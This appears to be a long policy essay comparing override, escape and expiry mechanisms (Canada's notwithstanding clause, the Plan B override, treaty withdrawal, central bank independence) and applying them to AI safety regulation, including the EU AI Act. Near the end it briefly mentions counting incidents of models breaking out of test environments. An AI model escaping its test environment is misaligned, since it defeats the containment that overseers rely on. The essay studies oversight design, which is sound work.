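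In December 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that Quebec could not ban languages other than French from commercial signs. The province responded by passing a law that kept outdoor signs in French only, and it used section 33 to protect that law. Ministers resigned from the provincial cabinet, and anger in the rest of Canada helped defeat the Meech Lake Accord, a set of constitutional changes that Quebec wanted. When the override expired in 1993, the legislature replaced the ban with a requirement that French be "markedly predominant", without using section 33 to protect the new rule.

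Governments then rarely used the clause. In 1998 Alberta's government proposed using it to limit compensation for people the province had sterilised under an old eugenics law, but withdrew the bill within a day after a public outcry. Alberta used the clause in 2000 to protect a law limiting marriage to a man and a woman, although only the federal Parliament can define marriage. Governments used it once between 2002 and 2017, according to one scholarly count.

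### The revival since 2018

The same count lists 26 uses of the clause since 1982, 12 of them by five provinces from 2018 to 2026. That is more than one a year, about twenty times the rate of the previous sixteen years. The totals depend on what one counts, and another scholarly tally gives 61 uses for Quebec alone. But the provincial increase is too large for a difference in counting to explain. The federal Parliament has never used the clause.

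Recent uses of the notwithstanding clause have also involved more prominent disputes. The Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026) lists Quebec's 2019 ban on religious symbols for certain public employees (Bill 21) and its 2022 language law. Ontario used the clause in 2021 to restore limits on election advertising by outside groups. Saskatchewan used it in 2023 to require parental consent before schools use a new name or pronoun for a student under 16.

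Ontario's next attempt failed within days. In November 2022 the province imposed a contract on about 55,000 education workers, banned them from striking and used section 33 to prevent courts from overturning the law under the Charter. The workers walked out anyway, despite fines of up to $4,000 a day each, and other unions prepared to join them. Their ability to close schools forced the government to back down. Four days after the law passed, Premier Doug Ford promised to repeal it, and the legislature did so the following week.

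Alberta passed a similar law in October 2025 ordering about 51,000 striking teachers back to work. It imposed terms that 89.5% of them had rejected, according to their association. The teachers went back and challenged the law in court. Within a month the province had also applied the notwithstanding clause to three statutes affecting transgender people, including limits on hormone treatment for young people. A judge had temporarily blocked those limits in June 2025 after finding an arguable case that they violated the Charter, and the override ended that protection before a full hearing. *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta* (Koshan, 2026) counts four uses of the clause in two laws.

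Saskatchewan had followed the same sequence of a policy, a temporary court order and then an override. In both provinces the government acted before a court had made a final ruling on whether it was violating anyone's rights, so voters who might have punished it for overriding a clear ruling did not have one to cite.

### The Supreme Court's ruling of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, in a case about Quebec's secularism law, Bill 21, the Supreme Court of Canada decided whether there are limits on how legislatures may use the Charter's notwithstanding clause. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used its override powers validly, according to the court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs no pressing objective, earlier court decision or other justification to use the clause, as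 CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports. By four votes to three, the court also rejected an argument that the Charter's guarantee of equality between men and women could defeat an override.

The court ruled unanimously against Quebec on one part of Bill 21, the ban on face coverings in the provincial legislature, which would prevent some women from serving there. Section 33 does not apply to the right to stand for election, so Quebec could not use an override to save that part of the law.

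The judges disagreed over whether a court can still declare that a law violates the Charter when an override keeps it in force. Such a declaration would change nothing in law, but Justice Andromache Karakatsanis argued that it would help voters by telling them how their representatives had chosen to override their rights. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that four of the seven judges accepted that courts have this power, and quotes lawyers who expect it to encourage more challenges.

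In *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, Hartery (2026) doubts that the court has settled the matter. Three judges would have made a declaration about Bill 21. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, thought one unnecessary because she would have struck the law down. In Hartery's view, only Justice Nicholas Kasirer had to decide the question to reach a result, so the others' support may not bind later courts. The same question is the main issue in the Saskatchewan case, which the court will hear in March 2027. Nine judges will sit, and three of them have not yet given their views.

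The dispute directly affects how politically difficult an override is. When Australia's government overrides the central bank under section 11, Parliament always sees why the bank disagreed. Under Canada's section 33, a legislature that invokes the override early enough can prevent any authoritative statement that it is violating rights. Court declarations would put such a statement on record, though possibly years after the override.

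### Whether political cost and expiry restrained its use

Fear of a political backlash seems to have restrained legislatures for about thirty years, but it largely stopped doing so. The backlash of 1988 and Alberta's quick retreat in 1998 would have discouraged other premiers. Such restraint weakens when a government uses the clause and goes unpunished. The governments that used it in Quebec in 2019, Ontario in 2021 and Saskatchewan in 2023 all won their next elections. Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a critic's account of the ruling, calls the re-election of Quebec's government "ugly", but that result is what one would expect if most voters supported Bill 21. Voters weigh many issues, so these results cannot show that the overrides were popular, only that they did not prevent re-election.

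An override may win votes if the court's decision is more unpopular than the override. The public can be angry at a court over details that had little to do with its reasoning. Administrative Law Matters' *The Notwithstanding Clause as a Constitutional Safety Valve* describes the reaction to a ruling against a mandatory sentence for possessing images of child sexual abuse. The offenders' conduct was horrific, but under the court's established approach the question did not depend on their circumstances. Several provincial politicians and the federal Conservatives still called for an override.

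Expiry has a better record, though there are few prominent cases.

| Override | Subject | What happened at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1982 | Every existing law | The legislature did not renew it |
| Quebec, 1988 | French-only outdoor signs | The legislature passed a milder law in 1993 |
| Alberta, 2000 | Definition of marriage | It lapsed in 2005 |
| Quebec, 2019 | Religious symbols at work | The legislature renewed it |

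An expiry date gives a government an occasion to reconsider an override, but has little effect if the government wants to keep it. The sign law is the strongest evidence that expiry can change a policy, because the party that had passed the override was still in power when it softened the law. Expiry may not have been the only cause, since a United Nations human rights committee had criticised the ban earlier in 1993 and public anger had subsided. The Alberta law probably had no legal effect even before it expired. With Bill 21, Trudeau's condition worked as intended, since Quebec held an election in 2022 before the renewal, but voters re-elected the government that had passed the law.

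The time limit is also irrelevant if the override achieves its purpose quickly. A law that ends a strike has most of its effect within a week, and its expiry five years later does not restore what the workers lost.

### A drug regulator overruled

The FDA is part of the US health department, and the law gives its powers to the health secretary. In 2011 the drug company Teva asked to sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive meant for use within three days of sex, without a prescription to buyers of any age. At the time, anyone under 17 needed a prescription. The agency's scientists reviewed studies of whether teenagers understood the label and could use the pill correctly, and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, decided to approve the request.

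On 7 December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, to refuse Teva's application. Sebelius argued that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11, and that Teva's studies did not cover girls that young. Hamburg said in a statement the same day that the evidence supported approval for all girls who could become pregnant. News reports described the order as the first time a health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA. President Obama, who faced an election eleven months later, supported the decision but denied having taken part in it.

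This override kept a rule strict when the regulator wanted to relax it, so it illustrates the danger of letting ministers insist on strictness when they give up nothing to do so. Sebelius needed no vote, waiting period or new evidence. Most of the burden fell on girls under 17, who had to find a doctor within three days, but adults were also affected because pharmacies had to keep the pill behind the counter and check buyers' ages. Teva lost sales. Obama won re-election, and Sebelius stayed in office until 2014.

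In April 2013, Judge Edward Korman reversed the decision in *Tummino v. Hamburg*. He found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and without scientific justification, and ordered the FDA to remove the age limit. The government appealed but gave up in June, and the FDA approved unrestricted sales of Plan B One-Step on 20 June, just over 18 months after the override.

An earlier dispute over the same kind of pill took longer to resolve because the interference was less open. In 2004 the FDA's leaders refused to allow sales without a prescription, although its scientists supported such sales and its outside advisers had voted 23 to 4 for them. The secretary had issued no order that anyone could challenge. In 2009, after a lawsuit had obtained testimony from officials, Korman concluded that political pressure had affected the decision. The 2011 override was at least a signed order, and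 the secretary's reasons and the regulator's objection were public from the first day.

### What would carry over to AI

The table compares these cases with a minister who licenses an AI model that a safety body has refused.

| Override | What the public sees | Who must explain | When results appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian or Australian central bank | A published order and perhaps a resignation | The government, and in Australia also the bank | Loan costs change within weeks, inflation over a year or two |
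| Rights, under section 33 | A law, often passed before any final ruling | Nobody | At once for the people affected |
| Plan B, 2011 | An order and the regulator's objection | The secretary, later in court | At once for buyers |
| Refused AI model | A new product on sale | Whoever the law names | Benefits at once, serious harm perhaps much later or never |

The Australian requirement for explanations would carry over best, because it does not depend on anything specific to monetary policy. The minister would have to accept responsibility in writing and give the legislature the safety body's reasons alongside the government's. Some of those reasons could be dangerous to publish, for example if the body had rejected a model because it gave workable instructions for a biological weapon. In that case, the body could publish its conclusion and show the details to a small committee of legislators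 with security clearance. The body should also be free to keep testing the model and publishing its findings after the override. The closest parallel is a Canadian court's declaration, but a regulator could report sooner, within weeks.

Investors would be a much weaker check on a government that overrules an AI safety body than on one that overrules a central bank. Kronick and colleagues want a directive to the central bank to go to Parliament first, partly so that bond markets can react to a bad one. If a government announced that it might license a model the safety body had refused, the developer's share price would probably rise. A parliamentary debate before the decision would still help, but the pressure on the government would have to come from legislators, experts and the press.

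Organised opponents of an AI safety override would also be harder to find, because the people whom a dangerous model might harm do not know who they are. Ontario's education workers, by contrast, knew exactly what they had lost through the override and could strike the next day.

The same difficulty affects lawsuits. If a minister blocked an approved model, the developer would have an obvious loss and could sue, as the opponents of the Plan B restriction did. If a minister licensed a model the safety body had refused, nobody might be able to show a specific injury until something had gone wrong. Courts would therefore check a government that tightened the rules more reliably than one that loosened them. The law could correct this by letting the safety body or a designated official challenge a licence. The court would need a strict deadline, because Korman's decision came 16 months after the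 Plan B override, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a much more capable model in ten weeks.

An expiry date like the one in section 33 would be useful if it applied to the override rather than the safety rule. A licence granted against the body's advice might lapse after three months unless the legislature renewed it, and the body's refusal would then take effect again. Expiry would come too late if anyone had already been able to download the model, as it does with the strike laws, so an override allowing such a release should require a vote beforehand.

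The understanding that a central bank governor resigns after a government directive would only partly work for an AI safety body. If the head of the body resigned because the government had overruled its refusal of a model, the resignation would alert voters who had never read a test report, but the minister might be pleased to fill the vacancy. If the deputy automatically took over for the rest of the head's term, the government would get the bad publicity without gaining a more compliant regulator.

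None of these measures would affect a minister who only threatened an override. The law could require the body to record every request from a minister about a pending decision and publish it, with the body's response, a few months later. Morris's argument for private discussion is a reason for the delay, since officials and ministers are less likely to admit doubts if they expect to be quoted the next day. Under such a rule, Howard's request about home loans would have reached Parliament along with the governors' objections.

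## Statistics and experiments on escape clauses and overrides

Measuring how often governments abuse an escape clause, or how much an independent body changes policy, takes more cases than a few histories of central banks and courts provide. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of treaties and more than a hundred central banks, and have run experiments on how voters react when a leader breaks a commitment.

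### Trade escapes after compensation faded

Rosendorff and Milner's model relies on governments giving something up when they use an escape clause. In *Seeking Escape*, Pelc (2009) compared this idea with the record of Article XIX, GATT's escape clause for industries injured by imports, and found that governments largely abandoned compensation after the 1950s. They kept using the clause, but Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that compensation and retaliation hardly mattered by the end.

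Governments now had to justify using the escape clause instead of offering compensation. Under what Pelc calls an appeal to exception, a government must show that its circumstances meet stated criteria, and other members can challenge the claim before the WTO. The United States had to defend its 2002 emergency steel tariffs this way. It lost, and lifted the tariffs in December 2003.

Charging a price for its use is therefore not the only way to limit misuse of an escape clause. But the steel tariffs lasted 21 months, and American steelmakers kept the benefit. An AI escape clause that allowed an irreversible release would need to require proof before the release.

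Pelc's finding also leaves open whether an escape clause that doesn't require compensation is harmless. Governments had other ways to protect their industries, including antidumping duties, which they used far more often. They also persuaded exporting countries to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and Helfer notes that such informal deals were often more common than formal escapes. Article XIX may have survived without compensation because governments used these other measures for many of their hardest cases. Members of an AI treaty might similarly agree quietly to ignore each other's breaches, so few formal escapes would be weak evidence that they were keeping to the cap.

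Criteria can also be so strict that an exception is almost useless. In *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Rangel counts two successes in 48 attempts to use a different set of WTO exceptions, which cover aims such as protecting health. The count excludes measures that no other country challenged.

### Flexibility and deeper commitments

Supporters of escape clauses argue that states will promise more if they know they can get relief in a bad year. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) tested this on the WTO, treating a national antidumping law as a sign that a state could use its main form of flexibility.

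States that join the WTO become more likely to pass an antidumping law, so simply comparing states with and without one would be misleading. Kucik and Reinhardt corrected for this statistically and found that states with such a law were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The lower tariffs matter most, because a state that planned to escape whenever it liked could sign any limit. The correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why states pass antidumping laws are right, and a state that is serious about free trade might pass one to win over nervous industries.

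This evidence favours putting an escape clause in an AI treaty, but misusing the clause could do more harm in AI than in trade. A country can cut thousands of tariffs, misuse antidumping duties on a few products and still trade more freely overall, whereas a single dangerous AI release could outweigh the benefits of years of compliance.

### Emergencies under human rights treaties

Several human rights treaties let a government suspend certain rights during a national emergency if it notifies the other members. Lawyers have long feared that repressive governments would use these clauses as cover for repression. Helfer describes a 2011 study he wrote with Hafner-Burton and Fariss, which tested whether they do, using data on suspensions and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007.

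The most frequent users of the clause were stable democracies with strong courts, and they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that voters and judges could not hold to account needed the clause less. When they did use it, they usually omitted these details and kept the rights suspended for years. A second study, by Neumayer, found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies than at other times, but democracies did not.

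The researchers argue that a democratic government files the notice mainly to reassure its own voters and judges that the measure is lawful and temporary. If this is right, a duty to report the use of an AI escape clause would restrain the states that already face scrutiny at home. To restrain the others, the treaty would need inspectors with a right of entry.

### Limited duration, notice and withdrawal

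Koremenos (2005) examined a random sample of treaties in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* to see why some have an end date. States were more likely to include an end date when they were unsure how an agreement would divide its benefits. Withdrawal and escape clauses seemed to solve different problems, but delegating decisions to an international body looked like a possible substitute for an end date. An AI treaty might therefore need an end date less if it had a capable standing body that could adjust the rules as evidence came in.

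Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how treaties let states leave. Of 142 randomly chosen treaties, 86 (about 60%) had a withdrawal clause. Nearly all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. The clauses usually required twelve or six months' notice.

The drafters seem to have matched the delay before withdrawal to the problem they faced. Treaties had longer notice periods when each member could gain by cheating while the others complied, because notice gives the others time to react. They had longer initial waiting periods, during which no member may withdraw, when governments wanted to bind themselves or their successors. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites a 2016 book by Koremenos that reports the same pattern.

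An AI treaty would face both problems, which is a reason to include both delays. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, which is at only the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements. But past practice is a poor guide here, because most of the sampled treaties are bilateral and the study explains what drafters chose without testing whether longer notice kept anyone from leaving.

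Long notice periods for withdrawal do not seem to put states off joining environmental agreements. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 such agreements, mainly with data from 2004 to 2014. It found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these protect each member against another's sudden departure. However, few agreements have such long periods, and signing is a small step compared with years of compliance. States also favoured the types of clause they had signed before, and Peacock et al. suspect that this is because officials become comfortable with familiar wording.

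Withdrawals from treaties are uncommon. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in his data, or 3.5%, and those 191 averaged about eight withdrawals each. Some withdrawals were routine, as when states left an old convention because they had joined its replacement.

Counting withdrawals gives every state equal weight, which would be misleading for AI. When the United States and the European Communities wanted developing countries to accept the full WTO package in the 1990s, they withdrew from the old GATT, and the other members had to follow or lose its benefits. An AI treaty that could survive losing twenty members without advanced developers might still collapse if either the United States or China left.

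### What expiry reviews have ended

The largest record of sunset reviews comes from American states. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 of them passed laws that abolish state agencies on a set date unless the legislature renews them. A 1982 survey by Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, covered about 1,500 reviews. Nearly one in five ended with the agency's termination, and about a third led to changes. *Sunset* (Kearney, 1990) found that about a third of the states had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

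So reviews do sometimes end programmes. But many of these agencies were small boards that licensed a single occupation, and closing one is easier than closing a regulator that a large industry and its critics are fighting over. We also cannot tell from the totals whether legislatures closed the right agencies.

By contrast, Canada's inflation target has stayed at 2% through every renewal since 1995. Kronick and colleagues report that the Bank of Canada uses each five-year cycle to study alternatives and has repeatedly found no compelling case for change. The target may be a good one, but the bank is also judging a framework it has defended for decades. If an AI safety body reviewed its own limits, the legislature would be wise to commission an outside review as well.

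### Central bank independence and inflation

Central banks offer the longest statistical record of delegation. Kronick and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 18 countries from 1970 to 1999, in which those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and also steadier output. The steadier output is hard to reconcile with Rogoff's model, in which a stricter central banker reduces inflation but makes output swing more. Either governments were causing many of the swings, for instance by stimulating the economy before elections, or the countries that chose independent banks were more stable to begin with.

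The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation largely disappears after 1999. By then most of these countries had both, so there was little variation to compare, and the weaker correlation is not evidence that independence stopped working. The earlier correlation does not prove that independence lowered inflation either, because voters who hate inflation may both support an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise.

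Independence is also hard to measure. Legal indexes score the text of a statute, and on these Canada ranks in the middle, mainly because its central bank may lend directly to the government, though it last did so in 1935. Some researchers instead count how often governors lose their jobs, but a governor who always obeys the government will never be dismissed. A third method is to check whether monetary policy shifts around elections and budgets, and by that measure Canada ranks closer to the top. An index of AI regulators based on their statutes would have the same weakness as the legal indexes, and could give a high score to a body whose head checks with the minister before every decision.

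### Who can change the law

A statute's protection depends on how many people must agree to change it. In *The limits of delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage (2003) compared countries and found that legal central bank independence reduced inflation more in those with several veto players.

Suppose one party controls a parliament's only chamber and the central bank refuses to cut interest rates. The cabinet can threaten to amend the bank's statute next week, so the bank gives way and its legal independence achieves little. If a rival party controls a second chamber, it can block the amendment, as Canada's Senate did with the bill against Coyne, and the threat is much weaker.

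Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, concluded that veto players matter for independent central banks but make no difference to exchange-rate pegs. A devaluation is visible to everyone, whereas interference with a central bank may go undetected.

A published cap on computing power is somewhat like an exchange-rate peg, if inspectors can detect a breach, while a licensing body that weighs test results is more like a central bank. In a country where one party can rewrite any statute, a simple cap might therefore be the stronger commitment, even if it fits the evidence less well. A country with several veto players can rely more on a body with discretion, although those veto players would also protect the body when it was wrong.

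### How often governments apply pressure

Few governments formally override their central banks, but many pressure them. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) used country reports to track 118 central banks quarterly from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10% of them faced reported pressure, nearly always for looser policy. Banks with strong legal independence were also frequent targets.

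*Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder's Econbrowser summary of an earlier version, also reports that 39% of the banks faced pressure at least once. If each bank had independently faced a 10% risk every year, about 61% would have come under pressure within nine years. The actual share was lower because pressure kept returning to the same banks. A new AI regulator might likewise face very little pressure or a great deal, depending on the country.

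Governments have usually pushed central banks for lower interest rates, which supports the assumption behind most delegated regimes that governments usually want looser rules than the ones they set in advance. If Keating did push Australia's central bank towards higher rates, as he claimed, that was a rare exception. Political pressure over AI may be less one-sided, because a government can gain votes by restricting an unpopular technology.

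Political pressure on central banks was associated with higher inflation, which suggests that pressure influences them even when no law changes. But causation may also run the other way. When inflation rises, a central bank raises interest rates, borrowers complain and politicians attack the bank.

### Voters who punish a broken promise

How much a leader loses by using an override depends largely on whether voters punish leaders who abandon commitments. Political scientists have tested this mainly with stories about foreign crises. In Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the US president stays out from the start, and in another the president threatens to use force and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher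 after the empty threat.

*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) used a similar experiment to study the president's reasons for backing down. The penalty was much smaller if the president said new information had shown that backing down was the right choice.

This is partly good for a delegated safety regime. A minister who loosens a rule because new tests show it is unnecessary need not fear the full penalty for breaking a promise, so that penalty is less likely to keep bad rules in place. But a minister who wants to win an election can also cite new information, and the respondents had no way to check the claim. Pretexts are especially easy to find in AI, where some recent test will support almost any decision.

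A hypothetical example shows how much a check could help. Suppose that new evidence justifies loosening a rule in 20 of every 100 decisions, and that in half of the other 80 the minister wants to loosen it for political reasons. If nothing deters ministers from citing new evidence, they will do so 60 times, and only a third of their claims will be true. Now suppose that the safety body publicly confirms or disputes each claim, and that it confirms 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will then confirm 22 claims, of which 18 are true. Voters who forgave ministers only when the body confirmed their claims would be right to do so about four times in five. The check would fail if the body were too stubborn to admit that the evidence had changed, which is a reason to let a second group of experts give an opinion as well.

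Voters may also react differently to loosening a safety rule than to tightening one. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) compared presidents who drop a threat with presidents who promise to stay out of a conflict and then intervene. Both lost support, but those who dropped a threat lost more, partly because respondents treated new information differently in the two cases. If a safety rule is like a threat against reckless developers, a government would lose more support by abandoning it than by imposing a rule it had promised to avoid. The comparison is loose, since foreign intervention involves national honour and soldiers' lives.

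The penalty looks weaker in trade, which is closer to ordinary regulation. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Chaudoin asked Americans about a president whose trade policy breaks an international agreement. The breach mattered mainly to people without firm views on trade and had little effect on the rest. A minister who licensed a popular AI model after the safety body had refused it might therefore lose few votes among its users.

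No published experiment appears to have tested how voters view a minister who overrules an AI safety body. Finke cites several polls on the easier question of whether to limit AI development. They suggest public support for limits in the United States and the United Kingdom, though Finke notes that data from most other countries are sparse. Someone who wants limits may still vote for a government that relaxes them if other issues matter more to them.

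### Selection, private threats and rare disasters

The effects of treaty clauses are hard to isolate because states choose the clauses themselves. Suppose long notice periods reduce withdrawals from difficult treaties from 10% of members to 6%, easy treaties lose 2%, and drafters use long notice periods only in difficult treaties. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a withdrawal rate three times as high where notice was long, and might conclude that long notice causes withdrawals. Statistical methods can correct for difficulty only if someone has measured it.

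Binder's data miss private threats and cases where governors give way before anyone threatens them. Countries with a free press may even appear to have more interference than countries where journalists are afraid to report it. The survey experiments avoid this problem by inventing the threat, but respondents face no consequences for their answers and haven't heard the weeks of televised argument that a real dispute might bring.

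For AI, the hardest problem is that the most important outcome may be too rare to count. Suppose that easy overrides double each country's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that the countries' risks are independent. The chance that 20 countries would all avoid catastrophe for 25 years would be 61% with difficult overrides and 37% with easy ones. Going 25 years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which rule was safer.

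Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, such as models that break out of test environments. These happen often enough to compare across regimes, but nobody knows how closely they track the risk of a catastrophe. A regime may also record more incidents because its inspectors are better at finding them.

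## Override, review and expiry clauses in AI laws and company charters

No AI safety regime is old enough for statistical comparisons, but several now have written rules for changing their own limits. The European Union's AI Act has the most elaborate set.

### Changing a threshold without a new law

The AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

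A fixed number like this can become outdated, so Article 51 requires the European Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. Such acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects in time, the change takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept this procedure.

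The EU treaties set the majorities needed for an objection. In Parliament, 361 of the 720 members must support it, so an objection backed by 340 votes to 200 would fail. In the Council, at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree, so any eight governments can block an objection there.

Each body can usually approve an ordinary law with fewer votes than it needs to object. But either body can object alone, while a new law needs the agreement of both and normally a proposal from the Commission.

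An objection is also weaker than an override, because it only keeps the old rule in place. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10²⁵. They could accept the Commission's number or keep the old one, but not set their own.

### Where loosening needs more proof

The majorities needed to object are the same whether the Commission loosens a rule or tightens it, but the AI Act often requires more evidence for loosening. For example, Article 7 lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses, which includes screening job applicants, if the new use is in an area the list already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

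Article 6 makes a similar distinction for listed systems that are exempt because they do only minor tasks. The Commission may widen the exemptions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that more systems are harmless, but it must narrow them if there is concrete and reliable evidence that narrowing is necessary for protection.

The 2026 amendments added another way to loosen the rules. By August 2027, the Commission must identify cases where EU laws on particular products, such as medical devices, already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit the overlapping duties, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. This works as an escape clause for a whole class of products, and the Commission judges whether the condition is met.

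A developer whose general-purpose model exceeds the computing threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again, which discourages repeated requests.

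### A delegated power that renews itself

The Commission's power to change the threshold formally expires five years after 1 August 2024, and the powers added in 2026 expire five years after 27 July 2026. The Commission must report on how it has used these powers at least nine months before each period ends. They then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends.

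Because opponents must act to prevent renewal, the clause works more like a review clause with a veto than a true sunset clause. The first deadline for opposition falls around the beginning of May 2029, about a month before the next European election is due, so Members of Parliament will probably be busy campaigning. Elections and renewals both follow five-year cycles, so later deadlines should also fall shortly before elections.

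If the power lapsed, the safety rules would remain in force. The threshold would stay at its latest value, and only a new law could change it. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, with the same majorities as for an objection, but revocation does not cancel changes the Commission has already made.

### The review timetable

Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets separate review schedules for different parts of the Act. It requires the European Commission to assess the high-risk list and the list of banned practices every year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on matters such as whether the high-risk list should cover new areas and whether supervision works well. It must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

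The yearly assessments end if the Commission's delegated powers expire. Parliament or the Council could therefore stop a regular source of evidence by opposing renewal, even if it only wanted to prevent the Commission from changing the rules by itself.

A review cannot change the banned practices directly. The Commission has no delegated power over them, so any change requires a new law. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council cited the spread of "nudification" apps and the duty to keep the bans under review. Developers of systems not meant to produce such material can avoid the ban by having adequate safeguards. The same law postponed many duties for high-risk systems, so reopening the Act let legislators tighten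 some rules and relax others in one bargain.

### An exception for emergencies

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems normally have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone can sell or use them. A national authority can allow a specific system onto its own country's market before the check is complete. RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* lists the grounds: exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, and the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue in the meantime. The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that rapid access to new technology may sometimes be crucial to people's health and safety.

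Suppose a hospital needs an AI triage system during an epidemic, and a full assessment would take four months. The national authority could allow its use now, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It must also tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If another member state objects, the Commission decides, and the authority must withdraw the permission if the Commission finds it unjustified.

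In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, as long as they request it during or soon after use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding a list of suspects does not undo an arrest that police have already made because of it.

This is a well-developed escape clause, with stated conditions, a time limit and an outside check. But "key industrial assets" is broad enough for a government to cite when it mainly wants to help a domestic company. The clause also covers only high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest. It does not let a national government exempt a general-purpose model from systemic-risk duties.

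### Who is independent of whom

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but it is part of the Commission, and the Act treats references to the office as references to the Commission. The commissioners therefore do not need a formal power to override the office, and they may face few consequences for overruling it. A commissioner who disagreed with the office's technical staff could settle the disagreement internally, and the public might never learn of it.

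The Commission has some independence from national governments. Each government nominates one commissioner, but EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. The French president would therefore have less influence over a decision about a French model than if a French ministry made it. The rule offers less protection from the Commission's own aims, because the Commission negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry as well as enforcing the safety rules.

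In 2026, a new law gave the AI Office exclusive control over many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and over those in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, demand access to these systems and impose fines. The law also promises it adequate resources but leaves the budget process unchanged, so politicians can still weaken the office by withholding money.

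For these systems, the AI Office can also close an investigation by making a company's promises legally binding. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks a promise or supplied misleading information. The company can also request reopening, so it can seek release from a promise that new safeguards have made unnecessary. The AI Office must publish the main content of these decisions, which would make it harder to hide a concession to a favoured company.

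The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. A Scientific Panel of 60 experts, none of whom may have ties to AI providers, can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, but it only advises. A stronger regime would require the Commission to publish the panel's advice and its own reasons whenever it decided against that advice, as Australia's treasurer must do after overruling the central bank.

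### Schrepel's comparison of eight EU laws

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) examines how well eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 can respond to change, using 14 criteria in four groups. The laws include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Chips Act (which supports the semiconductor industry).

| Group | Criteria | Findings on the AI Act |
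|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data; real-time data; machine-readable reports | Yearly reports on some topics, but no real-time or machine-readable reporting |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; review dates; whether review is compulsory | Indicators and frequent reviews, but no automatic change |
| Routes for change | Procedure; Commission's powers; parts open to change; directions of change | The Commission can change annexes, but not core definitions |
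| Learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start one; outside views; impact assessment | Several advisory bodies, but only the Commission can start a revision |

Most of the laws require some monitoring and set review dates, typically three to five years apart. Only the Digital Services Act provides for near-real-time monitoring, and only of the largest platforms and search engines. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision.

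The AI Act does better than the others on several criteria. Its yearly reviews are unusually frequent, it provides for wider consultation, and its AI Board, made up of national representatives, can recommend changes to the high-risk list and the bans. Of the laws compared, only the AI Act and the Chips Act define indicators for judging whether the law works. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes the AI Act as potentially one of the most adaptive EU digital laws, citing Schrepel's work.

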